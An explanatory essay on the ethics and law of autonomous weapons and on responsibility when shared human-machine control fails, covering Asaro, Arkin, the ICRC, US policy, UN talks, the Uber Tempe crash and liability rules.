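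A drone that can find motionless bodies for medics might also be used to find them for weapons. Longo reports that one ethics checklist calls for "hard stops", firm barriers to prevent a triage system from becoming a surveillance or targeting system.

### Dignity and human judgement

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued for a ban in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). The law forbids taking a life arbitrarily, and Asaro holds that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for it in that particular case. That person must interpret the law and ask whether to kill at all, even when the rules permit it. A machine that compares sensor readings with stored criteria does neither, so he concludes that states have a duty not to delegate the decision to it.

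Asaro compares this with a trial. A program that predicted every verdict correctly would still not give the defendant a hearing. On this view, better accuracy can't remove the objection.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, similarly objects that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors, software and machine processes (ICRC, 2022). It has also linked this objection to the dignity of the people killed and the moral agency of those who use the weapons.

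Critics reply that nobody in war has their case considered before they are killed, whether by an artillery shell or by a panicking soldier at a checkpoint. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, warned in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) against relying on dignity alone, partly because people disagree about what it means.

Asaro can answer that the artillery officer could have decided differently after thinking about the target. That answer is convincing when the officer knows something about the people there, but much less so when an officer approves a name after 20 seconds. The dignity argument therefore counts against careless human killing as well as machine killing, and a state can't satisfy it just by keeping an officer in the loop.

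### Could machines obey the laws of war better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually behave more ethically than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while it is unclear whether someone is hostile. Fear and anger don't affect its aim, and it can combine information from more sensors than a soldier can. Arkin also thought robots could avoid the human tendency to fit new evidence to expectations, which he linked to the Vincennes disaster.

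He supported his low opinion of human conduct with a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10 percent reported mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that sits between the robot's planning system and its weapon. It permits an attack suggested by the planning system only if the mission's orders require the attack and no prohibition taken from the laws of war applies. It then looks for a weapon and a method of firing that keep the expected harm to civilians within an acceptable limit.

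The difficulty is giving the robot the right inputs. A rule against shooting people who are surrendering is easy to write, but the robot has to recognise surrender, which can be ambiguous or faked. The law also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so someone has to tell the governor how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a bridge or kill a commander. The robot can then apply that number consistently, but the number may be wrong.

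Soldiers' emotions can also prevent killings. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recalls that his sniper team in Afghanistan saw a girl of about five or six circling their position with some goats. They concluded that she was radioing their position to fighters. Scharre believes the laws of war allowed them to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. A robot that followed those laws, as he understands them, might have fired. Lawyers could dispute his reading. A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but would have to think of each such case beforehand, which the soldiers didn't need to do.

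Arkin's claim is about what future machines could do, and only tests can establish it. He has therefore supported a moratorium on such weapons until they meet the standard, rather than a permanent ban.

### Would a ban cost lives?

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that if these weapons turned out to harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, a ban would give up that protection. Anyone who accepts Asaro's argument has to accept that more civilians might be harmed as a result. If a tired gunner hit a family's house by mistake, the family could reasonably ask why the army was not allowed to use a more accurate weapon.

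The argument depends on a fair comparison. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten people in every 1,000 attacks and machines wrongly kill six. If the number of attacks stays the same, using machines saves four lives per 1,000 attacks. But machines may make attacks cheaper and less dangerous for the attacker, and if the number of attacks rises by more than two thirds, machines will wrongly kill more people in total than soldiers would have. Even if the average is low, every copy of the software may share a fault that could cause many wrongful deaths before anyone notices.

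A ban on letting machines choose human targets would also allow software that restrains soldiers, for example by blocking a shot at a building marked as a hospital or warning that a child has come into view. This is compatible with Asaro's argument because the software never decides to kill, and it could provide some of the accuracy that Anderson and Waxman want to preserve. Automation bias would remain a danger, since soldiers might treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target was lawful.

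Jamming is a harder problem for supporters of a ban, because an operator who has lost contact with a drone can't approve its target. With some drones used in Ukraine, the operator chooses a target and the drone then follows it without a signal for the last part of the flight. A person still chooses the target, but can't call off the attack if a civilian appears after the signal is lost. Letting a drone search for its own targets after it loses contact delegates much more to the machine.

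The ICRC's case doesn't depend on machines always being inaccurate. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would pose no significant risk to civilians or to wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Arkin's ethical governor doesn't address the last concern, because a criminal could remove it.

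### Does the argument also rule out missile defence?

An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile normally kills nobody directly, so the dignity argument doesn't apply to it. The goal is clear, the crew is defending itself, and there may be too little time for considered approval. The ICRC does not want to ban such systems. Gisel, one of its experts, told journalists that it seeks bans on only two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the operator can't adequately predict, and those that directly target people (Al-Monitor, 2026).

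For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limiting the targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, military radars, tanks and warships. These are less likely to change status than a civilian bus that soldiers use briefly. But tanks and warships have people inside, so a machine could still choose to destroy a tank and its crew, though not to shoot a soldier standing beside it. That distinction makes sense as a way to reduce mistakes, since a tank is easier to identify than a combatant. It makes less sense if the objection is that no machine should decide to kill a human being, because that objection, like Asaro's reasoning, applies to the tank crew too.

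A rule that limits automatic fire to missiles protects aircrews only if the machine classifies objects correctly. The Patriot system's software classified two crewed aircraft as missiles, so such a rule would not have saved their crews. A navy could instead restrict automatic fire to objects that move in ways no crewed aircraft can. This would protect pilots if the system measured their aircraft's movements correctly, but it would leave the ship exposed to cruise missiles, many of which fly at about the speed of an airliner.

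Another safeguard is to restrict where autonomous weapons may be used. The ICRC (2026) would limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and allow it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A ship in an empty stretch of ocean could meet that condition, but the Vincennes could not have, because it was near a civilian air route. Applied strictly, the condition would also prevent a city from using automatic defences against a missile barrage, even though they might save thousands of people. Anyone writing a rule for cities would have to weigh the danger from a mistaken launch and falling debris against the danger from the missiles.

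### US policy

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop or ban weapons that choose human targets. Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need.

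The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior review. For example, a crewed ship may use an autonomous system under an operator's supervision to stop a sudden or very large attack, provided it targets objects and not people.

The directive gives "appropriate" no fixed meaning. US officials have defended this by saying that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable, because a missile interceptor and an assassination drone need different rules. But the directive sets no minimum for either, so an outsider can't easily say when a commander has used too little judgement.

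The directive's definition of autonomy has a second gap. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The senior review is for autonomous weapons, so whether a weapon needs it can depend on how broad a "group" may be. Selecting three trucks on a road is a fairly precise choice, but selecting every armed man in a district leaves most of the decision to the machine.

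### The UN talks

Countries have negotiated over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In July 2026 its group of experts drafted a set of rules. According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, realistic testing, and adequate predictability and reliability in how the weapons identify and engage targets.

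The draft does not ban machines that target people. The drafters also removed a rule from earlier versions that limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both the ban and the limit. Its proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Mines are a good comparison because they also kill without anyone choosing the victim, although they can't tell a soldier from a child at all.

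Suppose a commander sends 50 drones over a district for six hours, programmed to attack any man carrying a rifle. The ICRC's clause would forbid this. The draft without that clause might allow it, if the commander could show that the drones' effects were predictable and limited enough. States would probably disagree about how predictable the effects must be, especially where farmers and shopkeepers also carry rifles.

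The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations on the draft. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a mandate that most others support.

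Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty did. That treaty has greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly set a standard without binding the countries best able to build them.

### What the United States and China said

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first referred to "any military decisions" and then said that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise is much broader, since it would cover an interceptor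 on a ship, while the second might not cover a drone that kills one person.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants the two countries to communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is a general call from Xi, not a joint commitment about weapons. The more specific promise about military decisions comes from Bessent's spoken remarks.

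Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Neither has defined what it means for a human to be involved. The commander who launched the 50 drones was involved, even if the drones then chose every victim. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They could discuss the details there, but the channel does not by itself limit what either military may build.

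In an earlier, narrower but firmer commitment, Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither account covered how far a president may rely on a machine's warning that an attack is under way.

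## Who is responsible when shared control fails?

When a person and a machine share control, a court can convict the person but not the machine. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The state convicted only the employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Accident investigators also found serious failings in how Uber had designed the car's software and run its tests.

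### The Tempe crash

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the next few seconds from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
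| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It changed to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software identified an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The driver turned the wheel |

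Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that Herzberg was crossing the road. The designers also had not programmed it to anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training prepared drivers for them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Uber built in the one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms and relied on the driver to act in a real emergency, but the car didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

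Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Uber had solved the compatibility problems by the time it resumed testing nine months later.

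The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, including for most of the last six seconds. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. Either way, she was not watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The average driver in urgent takeover experiments reacted near the lower end of that range, so an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

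Uber's decisions had made such inattention more likely and harder to catch. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber knew drivers used their phones, because it had caught 18 drivers doing so in less than a year through the reviews it did carry out. It had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

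The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the state's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's actions and decisions.

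Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that without a second employee in the car, a crash had been only a matter of time.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to the person nearest a machine who takes the blame when the whole system fails. In this case the person absorbs the damage, which protects the technology's reputation.

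Operators can take the blame without anyone deliberately scapegoating them, because of how engineers and regulators define a failure. Regulators may treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then makes a mistake, only the pilot has failed by that definition. Boeing similarly exposed pilots to blame by assuming they would respond to MCAS within about four seconds.

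Elish used Tempe as an example before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and the later evidence only partly supports her argument. Vasquez deserves some of the blame because she could have braked, knew she was supposed to watch the road and broke a rule against using phones. But firing her would have left the next driver with the same software, cameras that hardly anyone checked and no second person in the car. Uber's changes after the crash are good evidence that the danger went beyond one driver. The company put a second person back in each car, installed a system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds, and removed the braking delay.

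Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a newspaper headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the fault emerged slowly, so investigators had identified it before the accidents became widely known. The technicians also could not tell that the machine was malfunctioning.

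In Tempe, by contrast, television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down, and within days the police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Operators may therefore be most exposed to blame after a sudden, public accident that they seemingly could have prevented. One counterexample is not enough to show which of these conditions matters most.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

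Elish worries that too much blame falls on one person. Some philosophers worry instead that there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines make this unavoidable.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house with a candle that is working normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning while in use breaks this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. This can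 happen even if the programmers made no mistake, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, but in 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons if nobody is responsible for what they do. He reasoned that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes.

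A maker may still be responsible for failures it can't predict individually. The lift's maker can't predict a particular delay, but can estimate how often delays will happen and decide whether to sell the lift. Matthias accepts that a maker may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. The same applies to the maker of a system that takes over an aircraft. A responsibility gap remains only when nobody could reasonably have known about the risk, or when everyone took proper care and the accident was bad luck.

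Responsibility can become unclear even when a machine doesn't learn. In Tempe, engineers wrote the rule that delayed the brakes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large organisations have long had this problem, because many people each contribute a little to a harm and each has an excuse. They distinguish four gaps, which an invented accident can illustrate.

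Suppose a helicopter has an adaptive system that takes over navigation when an EEG headset indicates that the pilot is overloaded. The pilot leaves the planned route to avoid another aircraft. The system mistakes the pilot's clenched jaw for overload, takes control and steers back to the planned route, and the two aircraft collide.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the helicopter accident |
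|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | The pilot, engineers and operating company each have a valid excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to each other | The engineers cannot explain why the software flagged the pilot |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The regulator relied on tests that the manufacturer keeps secret |
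| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | Nobody thinks that checking the rate of false triggers is their job |

The gap in active responsibility matters most to designers because they can check for it before anyone is hurt. It was also the clearest of the four gaps in the Tempe crash. Several people could fairly take some of the blame for Herzberg's death, but before the crash nobody at Uber had the sole job of assessing the risk of testing on public roads.

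### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps by designing systems for meaningful human control, which Longo describes as having two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible for it. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

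Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Auto GCAS, which pulls up a fighter aircraft without the pilot's approval, could meet both because its designers built in the pilots' own priorities, and designers and pilots alike understand when it will act. Having an officer approve targets may not satisfy either condition if the officer doesn't understand how the machine selected them.

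The helicopter system failed the tracking condition in two ways. It responded to a clenched jaw instead of the pilot's workload, and it overrode the pilot's reason for turning. A better sensor would have fixed only the first problem, because turning back towards another aircraft would have been wrong even if the pilot had been overloaded. The designers could have made the system check for nearby traffic, or take over a less urgent task such as the radio.

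Whether the takeover meets the tracing condition depends on what people knew. Suppose an engineer calculated that most of the detector's triggers would be false because overload is rare, and a manager at the helicopter company accepted that risk. The takeover would then trace back to people who understood it, and they would share responsibility for the collision.

Suppose the manufacturer advertised the detector as "75 percent accurate" and nobody asked how often pilots are overloaded. Tracing would fail because nobody understood the risk, but this would not excuse the manufacturer or the company, which had a duty to do the few minutes of calculation. A failure of tracing can therefore be evidence of negligence rather than a gap in culpability. The pilot has the best excuse, because the system took control without warning and for a reason the pilot could not have guessed.

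Critics can object that the two conditions are too vague to test. The pilot, the company and air traffic control may have different reasons, and it is unclear how well anyone must understand a system that even its engineers find hard to explain.

Parts of both conditions can be tested, however. To test tracking, engineers could change one relevant fact at a time in a simulator and check whether the system's response changes as it should. For Uber, an obvious case to test would have been a person pushing a bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk. To test tracing, an examiner could ask the responsible manager to predict what the system will do in 20 unfamiliar situations, then run the system in each one. A manager who got half the predictions wrong would have little basis for claiming to understand the system.

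Somebody still has to decide whose reasons come first and what score is good enough. Courts face a similar problem in deciding what counts as reasonable care, and they manage by building up examples. The vagueness is a good argument against a law that requires "meaningful human control" without defining it further, but a weak one against using the conditions to examine a particular design.

### When is oversight more than nominal?

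In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective human oversight. As Longo summarises them, the overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

Vasquez had the power, because she could brake or steer at any time. Her knowledge was incomplete, because although she could have seen Herzberg by looking up, the car did not show her that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg or was holding back the brakes. She failed on self-control, and arguably on intentions, by looking at a phone. But self-control depends on the job as well as the person. Few people can watch an automated car drive the same route night after night without their attention drifting, and Vasquez had already completed this route 73 times.

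The helicopter pilot may have had excellent self-control and intentions but could not intervene in time. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* quotes Gunhild Sætren, a Norwegian safety researcher, who lists time among the requirements for real control and contrasts such control with "a symbolic emergency button".

An overseer has to meet all four conditions at once. If each held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 66 percent of the time. An organisation that checks only whether its operators have a stop button can therefore greatly overestimate how well they protect people.

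In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher on the use of algorithms in government, argued that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The rules rest on an untested assumption that people can provide this oversight, and they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms". An agency can buy a faulty system, appoint someone to check it and blame that person for the errors. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green and compares vague assurances about a "human in the loop" to the greenwashing of polluting products.

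Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI working together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people outperformed the AI and worse where the AI outperformed people. Adding an overseer to a very accurate machine may therefore lower its average accuracy. Oversight could still be worthwhile, because average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an overseer would prevent a rare disaster, but its benefit should not be assumed.

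Green would require the agency to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before it adopts a system. Under a similar rule, Uber would have had to measure how often its drivers looked away from the road, and it already had the cameras to do so.

### Can liability close the gap?

Some critics reply that there is no gap in practice, because the law can make an organisation pay even if no individual was at fault. Many countries already do this for defective products. Such laws are a good answer to the worry that victims will get no compensation, and they give companies a financial reason to prevent accidents. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death.

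Victims can receive compensation through liability rules without the gaps in accountability or active responsibility being closed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "legal solutionism" to treat new liability rules as the whole answer. Uber's settlement was confidential, so the public did not learn from it how the car had failed. The NTSB explained the failure 20 months later, in a report that US law does not allow as evidence in civil suits for damages. A company can also treat compensation as a cost of doing business and leave a dangerous design unchanged.

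The critics are right, though, that it is rare for no one to be responsible. More often, several people and companies share responsibility, which is hard to divide among them. Current laws divide it in different ways.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties nearly match the conditions on power and knowledge, but a company could meet them on paper while giving an overseer too many cases to check.

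The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The duties do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws.

Article 14 also does not determine who pays after an accident. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. According to Wilson and colleagues, the proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim human involvement. A revised directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault.

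Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat more directly. While an authorised self-driving system is in control, prosecutors cannot charge that person over how the car drives. Instead, a company is responsible to the regulator for the car's driving and commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. Under an earlier law, insurers compensate victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government announced plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

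The protection ends a set period after the car signals the person to take over. If the period is too short, the person becomes liable for a situation they do not yet understand. The Act also gives no immunity to drivers who must supervise the automation, so it would not have protected someone in Vasquez's position.

A Florida case shows how a civil court can divide fault under supervised automation. In 2019, a driver in Key Largo was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

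In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The percentages are the jury's judgement and do not bind other juries. But dividing the fault allowed the court to hold the driver mainly responsible without excusing the company, which the criminal case against Vasquez could not do because Uber was not a defendant. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.
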